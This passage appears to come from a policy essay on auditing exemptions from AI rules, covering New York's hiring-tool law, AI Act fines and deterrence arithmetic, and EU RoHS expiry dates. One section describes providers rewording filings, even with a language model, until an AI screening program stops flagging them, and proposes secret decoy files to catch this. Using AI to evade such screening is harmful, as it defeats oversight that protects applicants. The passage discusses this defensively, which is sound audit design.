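The state comptroller, who had more power to ask questions, published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The comptroller concluded that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

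New York City staff reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and found one problem. State auditors rechecked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and whether the companies had posted the results properly, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, advises employers on such audits. City staff had a formal workbook for these reviews but had not used it or consulted the city's technology office.

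The gap between one problem and 17 is a good reason to have someone else recheck a sample. If the 17 problems were at 17 different companies, including the one the city had flagged, the two reviews would agree barely more often than chance (a kappa of about 0.06). But the auditors may have found several problems at one company, and they described the problems as potential, so some companies might have a defense.

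The comptroller's staff also called the city's 311 hotline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law, and the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. The department received only two complaints in the audit period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The main reason is probably that few applicants knew that a tool had scored them or that a law covered it. Misdirected calls probably matter less, because even if three in four real complaints also failed to reach the department, only about eight people would have complained in two years, in a city with millions of workers.

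The city's review and the state's recheck both started from companies that had published a bias audit and so had already accepted that the law might cover them. The recheck therefore measured how well those companies complied, but could not measure how many companies had wrongly exempted themselves. To find that out, auditors would have to start with employers like the 23 that replied "does not apply" and ask to see how they use their software.

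#### What has changed since

The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and watch demonstrations of hiring tools. But it refused to look for violations that no one had complained about or to study why complaints were so rare, citing limited resources and arguing that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The department had only two complaints and a review that missed most of the potential problems, so it would have had little such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

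The department's reluctance is easier to understand given what its commissioner at the time told the city council. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law.

A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over early in 2026 with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their hiring tools before the department contacts them. A council bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside the department to receive complaints and recommend enforcement, but it was still in committee when Hoodline reported on it.

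None of this changes who decides whether the law applies. The city's official page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still gives the 2023 rule as adopted. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how such tools affect city employees but does not change the three-part test. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. That would make the law much easier to audit, because an inspector could see the score on the screen. It would also cover employers that barely look at the score, which would have to pay for a yearly bias audit or switch the feature off.

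### Who should audit, and what they need to see

A body that granted an exemption, or failed to question one, has a reason to find nothing wrong with it. A separate public auditor doesn't have this conflict of interest, as the comptroller's recheck suggests. A national audit office could recheck AI exemptions, with help from engineers it hires or borrows.

Private auditors can add capacity, but who pays them matters. In New York, a bias auditor cannot have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the supplier. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor may lose the next contract. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found false data from both regulated firms and third-party auditors. For an audit of exemptions, the authority should assign the auditor, pay it from a common fund and recheck some of the auditor's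 files itself.

Students, journalists and campaign groups can search public records cheaply, and the city took its list of 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. But outside groups like these cannot examine what happens inside a company.

Access is often the weakest part of an audit law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules do not specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools, so neither they nor the auditors they hire can normally inspect the supplier's model or training data.

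An exemption audit can be done with less access than a bias audit needs. The auditor has to establish what the system does and how people use the result, which seldom requires the source code. The written reasons for the exemption, permission to submit test cases, the current settings and a sample of records from real use will usually be enough. For the 110 federal determinations, the auditor should get the written reasons from the agencies, because public entries can lack detail. A former White House adviser told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published less about its safeguards in 2025 than the year before.

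Records of use matter most when an exemption depends on how much weight people give to a score. Suppose an employer claims that a computer score is only one of five equal factors. It interviewed 50 of 1,000 applicants, and 48 of those 50 were among the 60 with the highest scores. That looks suspicious, but if the score is good, a careful recruiter might choose the same people without relying on it. The auditor should pick out applicants with low scores and strong records on the other four factors. If almost none of them got an interview, the score probably determines who gets one.

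Auditors need legal power to get such records. Wright and colleagues read Local Law 144 as giving the city no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the state auditors concluded that the city had this power but rarely used it. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. A law on exemptions should state plainly that the authority may examine any exempt system without waiting for a complaint.

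### Using AI to screen the files

A language model could read all 1,000 exemption files in an afternoon and flag the doubtful ones, which would let the auditors cover the whole register. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that automates a related job, the bias audits required by Local Law 144. They work for the company that developed the software, and they list data reliability among the difficulties they met. A program that screens exemption files would have the same difficulty, because it would treat a false product description as true. The auditors could therefore use it for some of the reading, but they would still have to run all the live tests themselves.

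The auditors also need to check files that the screening program has cleared, because that is the only way to find out what it misses. Suppose the program flags 100 of the 1,000 files, and reviewers confirm that 40 of those are wrongful exemptions. They then read 60 random files from the 900 it cleared and find nothing wrong. As many as 42 of the 900 could still be wrongful, so the program may have caught fewer than half of the wrongful exemptions. Reviewers would need to read about 250 cleared files, and find no errors, to be 95% confident that it had missed fewer than nine.

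The auditors would have to repeat the check regularly, because providers will learn which phrases get a file through. A provider could even use a similar model to rewrite its description until that model no longer flagged it. To test for this, the auditors can add invented files to each batch, including some that describe a ranking program in the mildest possible language, and count how many the screening program flags. They should keep these files secret and write new ones for each audit.

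## Penalties, expiry dates and withdrawal of exemptions

An audit that uncovers a wrongful exemption helps the people affected by that one system. It helps anyone else only if other providers conclude that a false claim would cost them more than it saves. For a provider that simply compares the two amounts, a wrongful exemption does not pay if:

audit probability × detection probability × fine > cost avoided

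Suppose a supplier has a program that ranks school applicants, and saves €200,000 by registering it as one that sorts them. The authority audits 2% of exempt uses, and its auditors recognise 80% of the wrongful exemptions they examine. The supplier's chance of getting caught is therefore 1.6%, so the fine would have to exceed €200,000 / 0.016 = €12.5 million for the false registration to lose money on average. With a fine of €1 million, the expected penalty is €16,000, and the supplier still gains €184,000 on average.

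### The AI Act's fines

When an authority overturns an exemption under Article 80 of the AI Act, it can fine a provider that misclassified the system to get around the high-risk rules or that misses the authority's deadline for complying with them. Article 99 sets the amounts, but Article 80 does not say which tier of fines applies. The tier that fits best is the one for breaching a provider's duties. Its maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever amount is lower.

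A small firm with a turnover of €20 million therefore faces a fine of at most €600,000. With a 1.6% chance of getting caught, its expected fine is at most €9,600, less than a twentieth of what it saved. The authority would have to audit about 42% of such firms to make the false claim unprofitable.

In 2026 legislators extended the lower cap to "small mid-cap" companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as companies too large to count as small or medium-sized, with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The extension does not cover fines for banned uses of AI.

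| Company | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 1.6% | Audit rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm, €20 million turnover | €600,000 | €9,600 | 42% |
| Small mid-cap, €150 million turnover | €4.5 million | €72,000 | 5.6% |
| The same mid-cap under the 2024 text | €15 million | €240,000 | 1.7% |
| Large company, €2 billion turnover | €60 million | €960,000 | 0.4% |

In this example, the amendment made a false claim profitable on average for the mid-cap, which would previously have expected to lose money by making one. For a firm with a turnover below about €8.3 million, no audit rate would be high enough to deter a false claim, because 80% of the maximum fine is less than €200,000. But a firm that small may have less to save.

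The lower caps are sensible because a fine of €12.5 million would take more than seven months' revenue from the firm that earns €20 million a year. Instead of raising fines, an authority can raise the chance of getting caught where mistakes matter most. In the audit example above, the authority examined 60 of the 100 high-stakes uses. The small firm's expected fine at that rate is €288,000, so it would lose money on average by making a false claim about a recruitment tool. The authority also examined 60 of the other 900 uses, where the expected fine is only €32,000.

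All of these figures assume the maximum fine, but Article 99 requires authorities to consider how many people the breach affected, what the provider gained, whether it acted deliberately, and whether it reported the problem and cooperated. An authority can also fine a provider that corrects its system on time only if it proves intent. If it could prove intent in only half the cases, it would have to audit 83% of the small firms.

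### What the calculation leaves out

Some providers with wrongful exemptions will never have made this calculation, because they misread the conditions. Clearer guidance would help them more than larger fines. Very large fines could also do harm by scaring a cautious company into paying for oversight that its sorter does not need.

A firm that deliberately cheats risks more than a fine. Schools may cancel their contracts, and rejected applicants may sue. The authority can take an uncorrected system off the market and recall it, which can include switching off copies already in use. Authorities elsewhere in the EU must do the same if nobody objects within three months. The small firm's losses from all this would have to reach €11.9 million to make up for the low cap on its fine. A firm that sells only the ranking program might lose that much, but one with ten products probably would not.

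Providers can also get caught without an audit. If rivals or former employees reported one false claim in ten, and the authority confirmed every report, the small firm's expected fine would rise from €9,600 to about €69,000. This is a large increase for the little work it takes to read the reports. If a provider never registered, the authority at first only orders it to register.

If the €200,000 is a one-off saving, the expected fine grows each year while the saving stays the same. At an audit rate of 2% a year, the firm's chance of having been caught reaches 15% after ten years. The expected fine is then about €89,000, still less than half the saving.

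### Expiry dates in the EU's ban on hazardous substances

An expiry date can end an exemption even if no auditor has ever examined it. The EU has long set expiry dates on exemptions from RoHS, its restrictions on lead, mercury and other hazardous substances in electrical and electronic equipment. The European Commission can exempt a particular use, such as lead in one kind of solder, if substitutes are impracticable or unreliable, or would probably do more harm than good. Any manufacturer can then rely on the exemption.

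The maximum term is five years for most equipment and seven for medical devices and monitoring instruments, according to ZVEI's *Factsheet exemption processes in RoHS and ELV* (2024), from the German electrical industry's association. The European Commission's *Exemptions Procedure* page explains what happens next:

1. A company that wants a renewal must apply at least 18 months before the exemption expires.
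2. The exemption stays valid until the Commission decides, even if the expiry date passes.
3. If the Commission refuses, manufacturers get another 12 to 18 months to adapt.
4. If nobody applies in time, the exemption ends on its expiry date.

The second rule protects manufacturers from a slow regulator, but delay also extends the exemption. Decisions took more than 24 months on average, and more than 60 requests were pending in December 2022, according to the European Commission's *Review of the Directive on the restriction of the use* (2023). A company that applied 18 months before expiry could therefore expect at least six extra months. ZVEI says that, after long delays, the Commission has sometimes counted the new term from the date of its decision.

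The European Commission did not decide on renewing the exemption for lead in solder with a high melting point until September 2025, more than four years after it was due to expire for most equipment on 21 July 2021. The exemption covers thousands of tonnes of lead a year. Companies applied for renewal in January 2020, a few days before the application deadline, and the Commission's consultants finished their study in February 2022. In *Exemption for lead in high melting temperature solders* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that companies used the exemption "sometimes without any technical need". Renewal requests for lead in glass and ceramics, also made in the winter of 2019–20, were not decided until 2025.

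The Commission divided the solder exemption into seven narrower ones and set short terms, so that companies would have to justify each use. The general exemption was due to expire in June 2027 and the narrower ones six months later. According to GreenSoft, a company that sells compliance software, the new dates took effect on 11 December 2025 and a renewal request arrived the next day. The request suspended the dates again. Companies could not have waited much longer, because a request to renew an exemption ending in June 2027 was due by the end of December 2025.

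### Do expiry dates remove exemptions?

Expiry dates remove some exemptions, but the share is hard to estimate. Assent, another compliance company, listed 35 that were due to expire on 21 July 2024. The Commission's original list had wrongly included at least one with a renewal request pending. Assent's *The Upcoming RoHS Exemption Expirations You Need to Know About* puts the current total at more than 200, but the two figures come from different dates, so they can't be used to calculate a lapse rate.

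The Commission also refuses some requests. Amarir and Osterman's *Status of Lead Exemptions in the European Union's Directive* lists two early requests for decorative lamps as denied. More recently, the Commission declined to renew a broad exemption for lead in steel, so that exemption will end on 11 December 2026. GreenSoft points out that some manufacturers may be able to use one of two narrower exemptions instead, in which case they could keep using lead after that date.

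The benefit of making companies reapply for exemptions is uncertain. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 2011/65/EU* (2023) could not confirm that regular renewals encourage companies to replace hazardous substances. Some applications repeated arguments made many years earlier, including the same estimate of how long a replacement would take. The list of exemptions grew from one page in 2003 to 18 in 2022, but part of that growth reflects progress, because the Commission had split broad exemptions into narrower ones.

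The expiry of an exemption changes little if a company keeps using the substance and nobody checks. According to estimates cited by the Commission, 23% to 28% of inspected equipment did not comply with RoHS. The rate for all equipment could be lower if inspectors choose products they already suspect.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2456* (2025) moves the technical assessments to the European Chemicals Agency and sets deadlines. The agency has 12 months from receiving a complete application to send its opinions, and the Commission then has nine months to decide. The process can therefore take 21 months, but companies can still apply 18 months before expiry. The decision on a last-minute application could come three months after the exemption's expiry date even if everyone meets the deadlines, and the exemption still continues if they do not.

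AI exemptions could avoid much of this queue. For a low-stakes use such as the school sorter, the provider could confirm each year that the purpose, model and number of users have not changed, and attach a new check of a few hundred applications. The exemption would then renew without a decision from the authority, which would examine a sample of the renewals. If the provider filed nothing, the exemption would end on its expiry date.

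Riskier uses, such as translation in asylum cases, may need an official to decide each renewal. If the authority received 500 renewal applications a year and decided 400, it would have a backlog of 400 after four years, and each new application would wait a year. A late decision should neither force a provider to switch off a useful product nor extend the exemption indefinitely. One compromise is to let the exemption continue for six months past its expiry date, then require the provider to monitor the system until the authority decides.

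### Events that should reopen an exemption

With yearly renewals, a change made a week after one renewal can go unreviewed until the next. The AI Act's definition of a "substantial modification" only partly helps to identify such changes. It covers changes that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment, but an exempt system has never had this assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The definition also covers a change of purpose, but a provider can replace the model or gain a million users without changing the purpose.

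Exempt systems therefore need their own list of events that reopen the exemption decision. The deadlines suggested below are separate for monitoring and evaluation because a provider can often start recording a system's output within a day, while a proper evaluation may take months.

| Event | Who must notice | How fast oversight should resume |
|---|---|---|
| A new purpose or function | The provider, or the customer if it puts the product to a new use | Before anyone uses the new function |
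| A changed underlying model | The provider, which should require notice from the model's supplier | Fresh checks before the switch, or monitoring from the first day and checks within two weeks if the supplier gave no notice |
| Growth past a set number of users | The provider, from its contracts; the authority, by adding up related entries | Monitoring within a month and evaluation within six |
| A serious incident | The customer, which must tell the provider and the authority | Monitoring the same day, and a pause if the harm could recur before anyone can prevent it |
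| A failed audit | The authority | Monitoring at once, and full compliance by a fixed date |

Adding the new "useful" label to the visa program would end its exemption before any officer saw the label. A new model in the school sorter would reopen its exemption and require a check of a few hundred forms. If the check found no problem, the exemption could continue.

Growth is the easiest event to prepare for, because the sorter's supplier will know from its contracts that it is about to pass 500,000 applications a year, often months before the admissions season begins. If a supplier splits a product to stay below that number, the authority can detect it by adding up entries that share a model or a parent company.

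The threshold for incidents that reopen an exemption should be lower than the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. One misfiled form would not qualify, but 200 from the same school should still reopen the sorter's exemption. The customer is best placed to notice such problems, so its contract should specify what to report and to whom.

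The AI Act lets the authority set the deadline for compliance after a failed audit. A separate procedure for AI that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights requires corrective action within 15 working days at most. An authority could apply the same limit to exempt programs whose mistakes are hard to reverse, and allow longer for those whose mistakes a clerk can fix.

### Who can challenge an exemption, and who must prove what

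People affected by a system have the strongest reason to challenge its exemption, but they often do not know it exists. Customers, competitors, employees' representatives and equality regulators should therefore also have the right to challenge exemptions. Competitors may have selfish motives, but they may recognise a ranking program faster than an inspector would.

RoHS already lets companies ask for the removal of an exemption. The German research institute Oeko-Institut is assessing one such request, alongside five renewals, in *Study to assess requests for renewal of five (5) exemptions*. The 2025 directive also gives interested parties three months to comment on each application. However, the Commission found that fewer competitors and campaign groups were taking part, which can leave it with only the applicant's side of the argument. In AI cases, an authority could make it easier to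 take part by publishing a short form and accepting a few screenshots as evidence.

The burden of proof under RoHS lies with the company that wants the exemption, but this has had limited effect. When national experts complained that the solder applicants had supplied too little information, the Commission gave the applicants a shorter term and another chance to provide what was missing. It warned that it would have to consider refusing renewal if data were missing next time.

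Under the AI Act, an exemption stands unless an authority finds that the system is high-risk. Under a fairer rule, the challenger would give a plausible reason for doubting the exemption, and the provider would then have to prove that it applies. For example, a parent might show that a school had opened applications in order of the children's marks. The provider would then have to show, with settings and records that only it can produce, that its program does not rank anyone. To prevent harassment, the authority could dismiss a challenge that repeats an old one without new evidence. It could also dismiss renewals that repeat old arguments without new evidence.

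Providers need protection as well. The AI Act requires procedural safeguards for fines, including access to a court. If one country restricts a product and another country's authority objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified.

### People who relied on an exemption in good faith

Good faith should reduce the penalty but not prolong the exemption. Suppose the visa program's supplier described the "useful" label accurately in its written assessment but wrongly concluded that the program still performed only a narrow procedural task. The visa office bought the program after reading that assessment. Neither the supplier nor the office deserves a large fine, but applicants need as much protection as if the supplier had lied.

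A practical test of good faith is whether the provider's description was true when it claimed the exemption. A provider that described its product accurately but misread the law could get time to comply without a fine. One that left the label out of its description would get neither the extra time nor relief from the fine. This also encourages providers to write full descriptions, since a vague one would not protect them later.

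The visa office should not face a penalty for a mistake it could not have discovered, but it should turn off the label when it learns of the problem. It should also review refusals in which an officer may have skipped a document marked "less useful". Officials might start with applicants who can still appeal or who face removal, as they have the most to lose from delay.

RoHS allows 12 to 18 months after a refusal, which would usually be too long for software. A manufacturer may need that time to redesign and test a component, but the visa program's supplier can probably disable a label in an afternoon. A hospital that has organized its daily work around an exempt program may need longer, with monitoring in the meantime.

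### The case for predictability

Manufacturers told the Commission's RoHS evaluators that slow decisions made it hard to plan and hurt their competitiveness. Many wanted longer exemption terms and transition periods. The Commission agreed that the current limits are too short for some products, such as medical devices that take years to develop, test and validate. An AI supplier could make a similar case. A school software company may sign a five-year contract at a price that assumes no oversight costs, and it could lose money if its exemption ended before the contract did.

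This is a good argument for telling companies in advance what will end an exemption and how long they will have to respond, but a weaker one for exemptions that never end. The solder manufacturers' trouble came largely from waiting more than five years for an answer, and a longer exemption would not have shortened the wait. A supplier that knows its exemption will be reopened at 500,000 applications can include the cost of evaluation in its contract beforehand.

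Competitors need predictability too. The Commission warned that long delays can hurt the companies that replaced hazardous substances first, because their rivals keep using the cheaper material. Similarly, a company that pays to have its ranking program evaluated can be hurt if a rival's identical program stays exempt for years while an authority considers the renewal.

An authority can give companies some certainty without giving up the power to act. It could promise not to reopen an exemption during its term just because a new official reads the same facts differently. That promise would cover an accurately described sorting tool until its next renewal date, unless the tool was given a new model or began to score applicants.
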